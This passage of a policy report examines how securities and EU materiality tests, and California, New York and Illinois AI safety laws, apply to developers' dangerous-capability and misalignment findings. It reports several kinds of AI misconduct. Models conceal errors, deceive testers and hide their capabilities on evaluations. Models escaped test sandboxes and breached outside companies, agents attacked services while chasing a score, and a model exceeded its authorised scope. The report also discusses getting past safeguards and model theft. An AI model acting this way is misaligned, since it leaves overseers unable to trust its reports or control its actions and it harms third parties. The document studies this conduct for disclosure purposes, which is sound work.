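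The harm must also be connected with the company, and here the company's product is the connection. The attacker may not be a direct customer. Opus 5.5, for example, is available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own. The European Round Table for Industry (ERT, 2025) told EFRAG that assessing impacts across several tiers of the value chain was unworkable and that reporting should focus on the first tier. If the EU had agreed, a developer might have argued that an attack by its customer's customer was out of scope, but the adopted text still covers indirect relationships.

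That leaves likelihood, on which reasonable people can differ widely. Suppose two assessors, Marta and Jonas, agree that there is a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that someone will use the model to kill 10,000 people. They also agree that severity takes precedence over likelihood, because the attack would violate the victims' human rights. Both think some risks are too remote to report, but they draw the line in different places.

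| | Marta | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change in yearly revenue that investors would consider important | 5% | 10% |
| Verdict on the delay, which costs 8% | Material | Not material |
| Lowest yearly chance at which a catastrophe is worth reporting | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Verdict on a 1 in 5,000 chance | Material | Not material |

Marta would report the finding under both tests, while Jonas would not report it under either. Their financial thresholds differ by a factor of two, and their catastrophe thresholds differ by a factor of 100. The larger gap is plausible because accountants have worked with percentages of revenue for decades, while hardly anyone has experience with attacks of this kind.

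One drawback of Jonas's rule is that it would also leave out a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of killing ten million people, or an average of 2,000 deaths a year. He could avoid this by lowering his threshold as the possible death toll rises. ESRS 1 doesn't require this, but it would fit the idea that severity comes first.

Developers' capability thresholds avoid the argument about likelihood because they depend on what a model could help someone do, whether or not anyone is likely to try. But developers can change them. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, notes that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to refer to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version requires that the model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. In June 2026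 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, although it thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The older wording might have led to a different judgment.

### Before or after safeguards

The volunteers in the trial used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, so that the developer could see its full abilities. The version on sale refuses most dangerous requests. Should the developer assess the impact of the version it tested or the version it sells?

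For harm that may happen in the future, ESRS 1 mostly supports taking safeguards into account. It counts safeguards that are already in place and working, but not a commitment to add protections when a model reaches the next threshold. This guidance is fairly new, and ERT's reply discussed it as an addition in the 2025 draft.

Safeguards make an attack less likely but not less severe. If they stop 98% of attempts, the chance falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 250,000, and Marta would no longer report the finding. If they stop 90%, it falls to 1 in 50,000, and she still would. Her answer therefore depends on a figure that is hard to establish. A refusal rate can't simply stand in for the reduction in likelihood, because an attacker can try more than once. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6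 Sol. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This overstates the danger, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses monitoring that could catch a persistent attacker.

ESRS 1 also adds a qualification that could matter more than the rule. Information about an impact may be useful to readers however well the company manages it, and the company must then take this into account in its assessment. People who live near a chemical plant have good reason to want to know that it stores a toxic gas, even if the valves have never failed. People could reasonably feel the same about a model that helps with weapons when its safeguards are off, because someone might bypass the safeguards or steal the model. The standard doesn't define these cases, so a developer with good safeguards would have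 some room to argue that its own case isn't one of them.

The financial test also considers the risk that remains after safeguards, but safeguards cost money. Delaying a model's release by two months for safety work might cut the likelihood of an attack by 98% and cost the developer $1 billion in revenue. The delay would make the finding less material under the impact test but more material under the financial test. Skipping the work and releasing on time would have the opposite effect.

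Developers already publish both kinds of judgement. Anthropic's weapons thresholds describe what a model can do. In its risk reports under the current version of its safety policy, the company judges how much catastrophic risk remains given its models' capabilities and its mitigations, as it explained in the first report. A reader who saw only the second kind of judgement would learn that the risk is low but not that this depends on the safeguards.

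### A model that never goes on sale

Suppose the developer never releases the model and lets only its own researchers use it. Investors weren't expecting revenue from it, so the company has no delay to report or customers to lose. If the model speeds up the company's research, that may be good news for investors. The finding would probably not be material to them unless it contradicted something managers had said about the model.

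The impact test does not require a product to be on the market, because it covers a company's own operations. Misuse is less likely when a few hundred employees have access to a model than when millions of customers do. But an employee could abuse that access, or a thief could copy the model, and the safeguards built for customers might not help. A thief might also get a less restricted version, such as the "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training that Anthropic used to measure how well Opus 5.5 could run covert influence campaigns. When assessing likelihood, the developer should therefore consider the security of its own systems and ignore filters that a thief would never encounter.

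In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that developing and testing more capable models inside the company poses risks before release. The company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks that summer, and restarted a large training run only on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

An annual report is a slow way to publish such findings, though the EU rules also cover some of those made after the end of the year. If the developer finished training the model in November and discovered the problem in February, before approving its annual report, it would have to update the report, because the danger already existed on 31 December. If it instead finished training in January, it would have to describe the event and its possible consequences if they were material. But if it discovered the problem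 in April, just after approving the report, readers might wait almost a year to learn of it.

### "Not reached" and "cannot be ruled out"

If the volunteers with the model did no better than the others, investors would seldom care, since most of them probably assumed that the model was safe. Under the EU test, a company generally must leave out information that isn't material. It could include the result as a clearly labelled extra if a particular user needed it, but otherwise it might have to leave the result out of the report.

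If developers don't disclose negative results, readers can't tell a developer that tested its model and found nothing from one that didn't test it. A negative result can also be less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. Readers who know this can watch whether the next model still has those weaknesses. Since Opus 5.5 did reach the lower threshold, CB-1, a developer in this position could reasonably treat the negative result as part of the information about a topic that is already material.

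Outside testing isn't always conclusive. METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, but the evaluation concerned AI research and development and was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

An inconclusive result is harder to deal with. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the most serious cybersecurity level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The company had reached this conclusion the previous night. Similarly, in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons, and it released the model under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards.

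Neither test lets a company treat an uncertain risk as no risk. *Basic* requires it to weigh the probability, and *Matrixx* rejected the demand for statistical proof. Under ESRS 1, an estimate can be useful even when measurement uncertainty is high, provided that the company explains its assumptions. ERT wanted companies to report impacts in the value chain only when they had "sufficient confidence" in their occurrence, severity and likelihood, which would have made the least understood dangers the easiest to leave out.

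For investors, a developer's precautions may matter more than whether it confirms a danger. A developer that delays a release because it can't rule out a danger loses as much revenue as it would if it had confirmed the danger. The public benefits from the early warning itself. OpenAI's warning about Astra gave other companies 25 extra days to prepare before OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level.

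Both tests mostly apply to what a company already knows, which leaves a gap. ESRS 1 requires only that a developer use reasonable information that is available without undue cost or effort. A developer that never ran a dangerous-capability trial would have no result to assess. It could still be liable for other statements, such as a claim that it tests every model for weapons risks.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic published

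Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take control of an operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

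No investor rule prompted the announcement. OpenAI had no public filings to make, and the four-day rule wouldn't have covered a capability anyway. The threshold came from the framework, and the company said it made the announcement because it was important to be transparent with the public and with safety and security specialists. If OpenAI had been listed, it might well have had to tell investors about the delay, but it could have done so in much less detail.

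Anthropic published the finding on Opus 5.5 in a system card, as it does when it releases a model. The card reports tests under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic wrote the second document to address legal requirements, including California's, so publication wasn't entirely voluntary. But Anthropic itself set the thresholds and judged where the model stood. The card also gives reasons, which a statement that the model "may be misused" would not.

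Both companies also had commercial reasons to publish. A developer that reports dangerous capabilities is also advertising how capable its model is, and customers whose requests fail will want an explanation. We should be careful about treating these two cases as evidence of what a developer would do with a finding that had no such advantages.

### When publishing could cause harm

A stronger reason not to publish is that the findings might help an attacker. If a company announces that its model can help with weapons, criminals learn which model to try and hostile governments learn which one to steal. Details of the trial could do more harm, because they might reveal which steps the volunteers found difficult and how the model helped them complete those steps.

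Anyone can try a released model, so publishing only the conclusion that it has a dangerous capability tells criminals little that they couldn't find out themselves. The conclusion is more useful to a thief if the model is unreleased, since the thief might not otherwise know that it was worth stealing. Publishing the method is dangerous in both cases. A developer can usually avoid this danger by publishing the conclusion without the method. For example, Anthropic's public summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 states in one sentence that Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same chemical and biological protections as an earlier model. OpenAI similarly disclosed that Astra had found and used two unknown flaws during testing, but did not describe them while it was still reporting them to the software's maintainers.

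The ESRS exemptions for classified information and security would allow this omission. The security wording refers to "a natural person" or "a legal person", which fits a threatened employee better than a whole population, but a developer could probably still rely on it. A national law against spreading weapons information would give the developer a clearer basis, because companies may also omit whatever EU or national law protects from disclosure.

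The rule on commercially sensitive information is stricter in one way. A company that says disclosure would seriously damage its commercial position must first consider whether it could publish the information in another form, such as an aggregate. It also can't justify the omission on the grounds that companies outside the EU don't have to report the same information. A developer might prefer to use the looser trade-secret exemption for its test methods. That exemption would be hard to use for the tests' conclusion if the developer had already published it in a system card, because the conclusion would no longer be secret.

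If a developer publishes only its conclusion, nobody outside can check it. The developer could show the method to a trusted evaluator in confidence and publish the evaluator's verdict. METR's work on Opus 5.5, though it covered a different subject, suggests how this might work. METR had access to the model for ten business days under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. That gives readers more than the developer's word, but an evaluator checking a weapons finding would need more time, more independence, and specialists who are allowed to see the dangerous parts.

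## Misalignment findings under the two tests

A weapons finding at least makes the potential harm clear, but when a model deceives its testers, usually nobody is harmed because the testers catch the lie. The deception matters as evidence of how the model or its successors might behave elsewhere, and of how far the developer can trust its other tests. Both materiality tests depend on consequences, so someone has to work out what the deception could lead to before applying either one.

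### From a finding to a risk

Suppose a publicly listed developer sells a model that does bookkeeping for small businesses. Its testers simulate 2,000 jobs in which the model makes an error and then has to report to a supervisor. The model conceals the error in ten of them (0.5%). To assess the risk, the developer has to estimate how often the model makes errors in real jobs, how often it would conceal those errors, how often customers would miss them, and what a missed error costs.

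The developer expects 40 million jobs next year with an error in 1% of them, which gives the model 400,000 opportunities. The other estimates are largely guesswork.

| | Reassuring estimates | Worrying estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors the model conceals | 0.05% | 5% |
| Concealed errors per year | 200 | 20,000 |
| Share of these that customers miss | 10% | 50% |
| Average cost of a missed error | $2,000 | $20,000 |
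| Cost to customers per year | $40,000 | $200 million |

The reassuring rate is a tenth of what the testers measured, because they designed the jobs to provoke concealment and ordinary bookkeeping may provoke it less. The worrying rate is ten times what they measured, because the model may have behaved better when it suspected a test. Both rates are compatible with the same ten transcripts, but the totals differ by a factor of 5,000. A developer that would rather not report the finding could choose the reassuring estimates without lying. It could narrow the range by checking a sample of real jobs, and an auditor could reasonably ask why it hadn't.

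Even the worrying estimates leave out harm from future models, which concerns many safety researchers most. A tendency to conceal errors would do far more damage in a successor that might run a hospital's computers than in this year's model, which keeps books. To estimate that damage, the developer has to predict how a model it hasn't trained will behave in a use it hasn't yet sold. Both tests allow such an estimate, since *Basic* sets no minimum probability and the EU standard's long term has no end date, but an estimate that depends on so many uncertain predictions is easy to dismiss. The developer may also expect to fix the problem first, and it may be right. But training against the behaviour could teach the model only to avoid it in tests, which would lower the measured rate without reducing the risk.

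Evidence that a model deceives its testers can also weaken findings about other risks. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model can help people make a weapon, and runs a trial that would detect this ability 95% of the time. The model does badly, which cuts the chance to about 1.2%. Then other testers discover that the model sometimes hides what it can do. If there is a 30% chance that a capable model would have failed the trial on purpose, the chance that this one is capable goes back up to about 7.7%, even though nobody has run a new weapons trial. A developer that assessed the deception in isolation might record it as a minor quirk and never reassess the weapons result.

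### A lie told to testers

Under the EU rules a company assesses its impacts. A model's lie in a laboratory test affects nobody, so it isn't an impact, but it is a reason to think that a harmful impact is more likely, as rust on the storage tank at the dye works is a reason to expect a burst. If the company already reports that potential impact, the finding may belong in the report too. If the company had left the impact out as too remote, the finding could make it reportable. But if the company never listed the impact as a potential one, it has nowhere to record the finding.

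The bookkeeping developer's answer therefore depends on which impacts it lists. Customers' losses from concealed errors might fall below its threshold. People losing control of a model that runs important systems could cost lives, so severity would take precedence over likelihood. The developer probably had to report that matter anyway, and the deception result would be evidence about it. The developer would still have to decide whether omitting the result could influence readers' decisions. A hospital deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised would surely want to see it.

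Investors could care about misalignment before it harms anyone, because an AI bookkeeper that hides its mistakes is a defective product. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said the more immediate question for investors was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to scale.

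Still, investors probably assume that every model misbehaves sometimes, and a developer that regularly publishes its rates has already told them how often. They could learn more from a change in direction than from the level. For example, the rate at which Anthropic's Mythos models went outside their sandbox fell from 39% to 3.1% over three versions. If the next version's rate were 25%, investors would have reason to doubt that the company had the problem under control, even though 25% is well below 39%. SEC staff reason in a similar way about accounting errors that hide a change in the trend of earnings.

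### A model that recognises a test

A model's remark that a task looks like a test is harmless and often correct, but it matters because it affects how to interpret the other results.

Suppose testers run 10,000 scenarios and the model misbehaves in 100 of them (1%). In 4,000 runs its output mentions that it may be in a test, and it misbehaves in four of these (0.1%). In the other 6,000 it misbehaves in 96 (1.6%). If the developer tells customers that the model misbehaves in 1% of tests, the statement is true, but 1.6% is probably a better guide to real work. Even that may be too low, since the model could have detected a test without mentioning it. The gap may also arise because the scenarios that look artificial are easier, and the model would have behaved well in them anyway. The testers could check this by rewriting the same scenarios to look more realistic.

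The model's suspicion would probably not be material by itself under either test, but it can affect what a company has to say about other findings. A 10-K that gave the 1% figure without the split might contain a half-truth, although the omission would matter only if the misbehaviour rate mattered to investors. Under ESRS 1, a company that reports a very uncertain estimate has to explain its assumptions, so the split would belong beside the figure. A developer that publishes no figure has much less reason to mention the suspicion.

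The answer changes if the model recognises nearly every test, because the developer would then have almost no evidence of how the model behaves when it believes its actions are real. An investor who had relied on the developer's safety claims would want to know this, and so would anyone exposed to the model.

### Small findings taken together

Most misalignment findings are minor. For example, a model exaggerates its progress or opens a file it was told to leave alone, and the testers find a plausible excuse for each episode. A developer could collect dozens of these findings and think none worth reporting.

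US rules give limited guidance on combining such findings. SEC staff expect companies to consider accounting errors together as well as separately. The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident also includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", so a company can't dismiss three linked break-ins by judging each one alone. Neither provision covers a set of test results. But the Supreme Court's test refers to the total mix of information, and an investor who had all the findings probably wouldn't consider each one in isolation.

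The ISSB's general standard, IFRS S1, is more explicit. In its example, a company faces several risks that could each disrupt its supply chain. Information about any one of them might be immaterial because disruption from that source is very unlikely, while information about the combined risk is material.

The ESRS should produce the same result, because companies assess impacts, not individual findings. If five findings all bear on the chance that a model will damage customers' systems, they should count toward one estimate. A company could avoid this by dividing the impact into narrow pieces, such as damage by one model to one kind of system, until each piece fell below its threshold.

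Several findings are stronger evidence of a real problem if they have separate causes. Suppose a developer has four findings, and each has an 80% chance of a harmless explanation. If the explanations are independent, the chance that all four are harmless is only about 41%, so there is probably a real problem. If all four come from the same badly worded instruction, they amount to one finding, and the chance of a real problem is still 20%. The developer should also compare rates instead of raw counts. Three intrusions in 300 test runs suggest a much more frequent problem than three in 141,000, and a rule based on counts would penalise developers for running more tests.

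### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Except in the Hugging Face case, the tests involved Irregular, an Israeli company that assesses models' cybersecurity skills, and the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

| Developer | What happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
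|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems in May | Late July | 18 September |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 entered an outside service's systems | Apparently late July | 5 August |
| OpenAI | Its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July | 20 July | The attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role later that month |
| Anthropic | Claude models entered three organisations' systems | Late July, after a review of its records | 30 July |

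Google took the longest to go public. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, but it told the public only after the Wall Street Journal made inquiries. It therefore waited about seven weeks to tell the public, after apparently not knowing for two months or more.

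Google's explanation amounts to a materiality judgement. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Google saw no need for public disclosure because the model did no harm and stopped each time it recognised that it had reached a real company. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outside researchers to find and report security flaws, but the three companies had not invited Gemini. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that industry observers saw the intrusions as a serious failure of containment.

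Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* notes that Google also denied this was misalignment, on the grounds that the model stopped itself. The argument is partly persuasive. The testers had told Gemini to get information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, so in one run the model seems to have mistaken its target. In the other two runs it entered companies that apparently had different names, which is harder to explain as confusion. The model deserves credit for stopping, but by then it had already exceeded its authority.

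### Would either test have forced Google to speak sooner?

Google's parent, Alphabet, was publicly traded throughout, so the investor test applied. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports revenue of $229.7 billion for the first half of the year, and three intrusions that did no damage were tiny beside that. By mid-September investors also knew that three rivals had experienced similar trouble, so the news added little to the total mix of information.

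Alphabet's share price is consistent with this. The shares were up 0.25% in after-hours trading on the Friday the news came out. On the Monday they were up 0.33% at one point, according to finanzen.at's *Alphabet-Aktie dennoch fester* (2026), although Ireland's data protection regulator had just fined Google more than €400 million over location data. Both movements are too small to interpret. In October, the shares fell 12.29% in a day after disappointing quarterly results, and Alphabet lost almost half a trillion dollars in value, according to ČT24's *Google podcenil rizika AI, akcie jeho domovské firmy rekordně oslabily*. Investors were worried about advertising and spending.

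Google also benefited from the timing. Alphabet signed its second-quarter 10-Q on 22 July, shortly before Irregular's warning, and its next quarterly results came in October, so the seven weeks of silence fell between two periodic reports. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K covers dangers to a company's own systems, so it probably didn't apply, and an 8-K would most likely have been voluntary. Press coverage of the incidents mentions no SEC filing about them.

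Alphabet's sale of new shares complicates the question of materiality. In June it set up a programme to sell up to $40 billion of them, and IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reports that it raised $12.4 billion this way in the third quarter. Some of those sales may have come after Google learned of the intrusions. Offering documents carry stricter liability than ordinary reports, so if the intrusions had been material, people who bought those shares might have had a claim. The intrusions probably weren't material, but a company raising billions from the public has more reason to have that judgement checked.

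Under the impact test, the intrusions are low in severity if Google's account is right, because they did no damage and the owners were told. A more serious potential impact is that a model under test might damage a real hospital or power company, and the three intrusions are evidence that this could happen. If the full EU test applied to Alphabet, the company might have had to describe that danger, but only in an annual report published months later. So neither test would have required Google to disclose the intrusions before September. Earlier disclosure might have helped other companies less than it seems, because Anthropic had described the same faulty arrangement on 30 July.

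### Meta and an unanswered question about damage

Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, report that Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August, the same day that the technology publication The Information broke the story. Irregular had alerted Meta earlier, apparently in late July when it alerted the other developers, so Meta probably knew about the breach for a week or two before confirming it. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

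The Information also reported that the model had made changes inside the other company's systems, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). This matters for severity because an intruder who alters a system may leave its owner unsure what still works, while one who only looks around leaves little to repair. Meta didn't describe the changes when it confirmed the breach, so it is hard to say whether the actual impact was material. A trivial change that the owner reversed in an hour would not be material.

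The breach was most likely to affect Meta's profits through business customers for its AI. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Griffin and Metz that corporate buyers were looking more closely at AI providers' security, and that Meta could trail the big cloud companies as a result. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so even a real setback with those buyers would probably have been too small to make the breach financially material. No SEC filing about the breach or clear share-price reaction has come to light. Neither test would clearly have required Meta to disclose the breach sooner, and the impact test might not have required disclosure at all.

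### OpenAI and Anthropic before listing

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It announced this before the end of July. OpenAI was private, so it did not have to file an 8-K and had no public share price.

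If OpenAI had been listed, the attack would probably have been material to its investors. It sells little besides AI, and it paused some of its training that summer to strengthen its security. Republican state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents about the breach, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*. The Justice Department could also argue in such cases that a developer had recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct, according to CNA. Most of this was still uncertain on 20 July, but under *Basic* a company has to weigh events that haven't happened yet. The attack would very likely have met the impact test as well, because many other developers rely on Hugging Face. Even so, OpenAI disclosed its role sooner than a yearly report would have, and probably about as fast as the four-day rule would have required.

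Engadget reports that OpenAI later revealed that its agents had also hacked RubyGems, a community-run service for distributing software, in May. It is unclear when OpenAI learned of this. If it knew before July, reviewing its findings together might have shown that the behaviour was not a one-off, which would have made the case for disclosure much stronger. If it found out only by searching its records after the Hugging Face attack, it could not have recognised the pattern in time.

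METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. This finding helps in assessing future risk because the cause of the attack affects whether it could happen again. Choosing fictional names more carefully should make attacks caused by a mistaken target rarer, but an attack that comes from chasing a score could recur in any task where the model would benefit from knowing how its work will be graded.

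Anthropic found its three intrusions by reviewing its records after OpenAI's announcement. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that Anthropic saw no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals. The models had been told the environment was a simulation with no internet connection. Anthropic disclosed the intrusions on 30 July, about four months before it listed.

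Neither test would have required Anthropic to disclose the incidents sooner, because it hadn't noticed them, even though the evidence was in its own logs. A fraud claim under Rule 10b-5 would be hard to prove if nobody had read the logs. But under Section 11, a prospectus claiming that a company's models had never entered an outside system could create liability even if the contrary evidence was unread. A developer preparing to list therefore has a good financial reason to search its logs first, more so than one with no plans to sell shares to the public.

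The Irregular incidents also show a limit of both materiality tests, which don't require a company to combine its findings with its competitors'. Each company judged only its own intrusions and could reasonably call them minor. Seen together, the intrusions showed that the same weakness affected four of the leading developers. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, a problem no single company could have seen in full. An authority that received incident reports from all of them, as some AI safety laws now provide, would be better placed to combine the findings.

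### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests. No outside victim was reported, but the finding had an immediate commercial effect because managers decided not to sell the product.

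This makes it much easier for investors to work out the risk from the finding. They only need to estimate what the company loses by not selling the model, not what a model that oversteps its authority might do. The hypothetical developer in the weapons example expected revenue of $12 billion, half of it from its new model. If shelving that model reduced revenue by $2 billion, after some customers settled for the old one, the developer would lose 17% of its expected revenue, which few investors would ignore.

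The finding would become material before managers decide whether to shelve the model. If there is a 10% chance that they will shelve it after the first bad result, the expected loss is 1.7% of revenue. If an attempted fix fails and the chance rises to 50%, the expected loss is 8.3%. Many investors would consider the news important by then, although managers might still hope to release on time.

It is less certain that the developer would have to disclose it at that point. No 8-K item clearly covers a cancelled product, and courts disagree about whether a company must correct a forecast that was reasonable when made. The developer couldn't safely repeat a promised release date once it had serious doubts. At the end of the quarter, Item 303 would probably require it to discuss the uncertainty about revenue, but not what the model had done.

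OpenAI had none of these obligations because it was private, and the public learned the news from the Wall Street Journal on 28 September. Its listing plans may also have suffered. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman had signalled the company wouldn't go ahead with its share offering amid mounting safety risks.

The impact test gives a less certain answer. A shelved model has no customers, so the chance that it will harm any is close to zero. Its testers and any staff who still use it could be exposed to the same behaviour, and that exposure would count as part of the company's own operations. The answer depends more on whether GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, has a weaker form of the same tendency. If it does, the finding is evidence about a product already in use, and the impact test might well require disclosure. Disclosure probably would not be required if the problem came from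 something new in the later model's training. People outside OpenAI can't easily tell which is the case, and the decision to hold back the later model doesn't show whether Astra has the problem.

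## Public-harm thresholds in AI safety laws

California, New York and Illinois now require frontier developers to disclose information because of the harm their models could do to the public, whether or not investors would care. The three states define that harm in nearly the same way, with numerical thresholds. The EU has a looser definition for the most capable models.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

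California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

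- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people could already get in much the same form from another public source.

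The figures are a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that uses the same two figures, does not count a fall in share prices as lost property. Under that bill, a model that wiped $100 billion off its developer's market value but hurt nobody else would not reach the threshold, although an investor would consider the loss material.

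### What California makes developers disclose

A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does if they could. Whenever it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, it also has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card.

SB 53 treats unreleased models differently. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally. The public does not see these summaries.

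Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that injures or kills someone, loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

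### Material to whom?

SB 53 uses the word "material" repeatedly but does not define it. In phrases such as "material risk" and "materially contribute", the word describes how large a danger is or how much the model contributed to it. This meaning does not depend on any particular reader, so a risk can be material even if nobody has heard of it.

The word "material" is closer to its securities-law meaning in the ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, because a statement has to mislead somebody. The legislature's findings refer to giving "the government and the public" accurate information and don't mention investors. A court would therefore probably ask whether the falsehood mattered to the people the law protects, though it might borrow some reasoning from *TSC* or consumer law.

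Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives no useful help with weapons, although its own trial found that it does. If the model's sales don't depend on whether it gives such help, investors might not consider the claim important. But the public and the emergency services would, so the developer would probably have broken California's law. The law exempts false statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A careless false statement can therefore break it, whereas investors suing under Rule 10b-5 have to show at least extreme recklessness.

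Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach. This weakens enforcement if the office has too few staff or cannot find out that a statement was false, but it also protects developers from lawsuits by people who feel misled.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then rewrote it to match California's law more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both states require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

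The largest difference is New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can pass them to other agencies. The office must also produce a yearly report starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also receives the confidential quarterly summaries of internal risk. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* adds that private individuals cannot sue under the act.

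Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on the same day as New York's act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies a compulsory independent audit as its main addition. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, requires yearly audits from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

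The auditor checks whether the developer followed the rules, including its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. That is narrower than checking whether the model is safe, so a developer that perfectly follows a weak framework could get a clean report. But an auditor with access to unredacted documents could notice that a published summary left out an alarming result.

Illinois's 72-hour clock also starts earlier than the SEC's four-business-day clock. The Illinois clock runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by putting off a formal decision. If a developer learned this on the morning of Friday 8 January 2027, its report would be due in Illinois on Monday morning and in California by 23 January. If the incident also fell under Item 1.05 and the company judged it material the same Friday,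 its 8-K would be due on Thursday 14 January.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers such as those to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model carries such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

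The code sets no numerical threshold for harm, such as 50 people or $1 billion. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. Signatories must also look for other risks. Each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable and must justify that decision to the Commission's AI Office.

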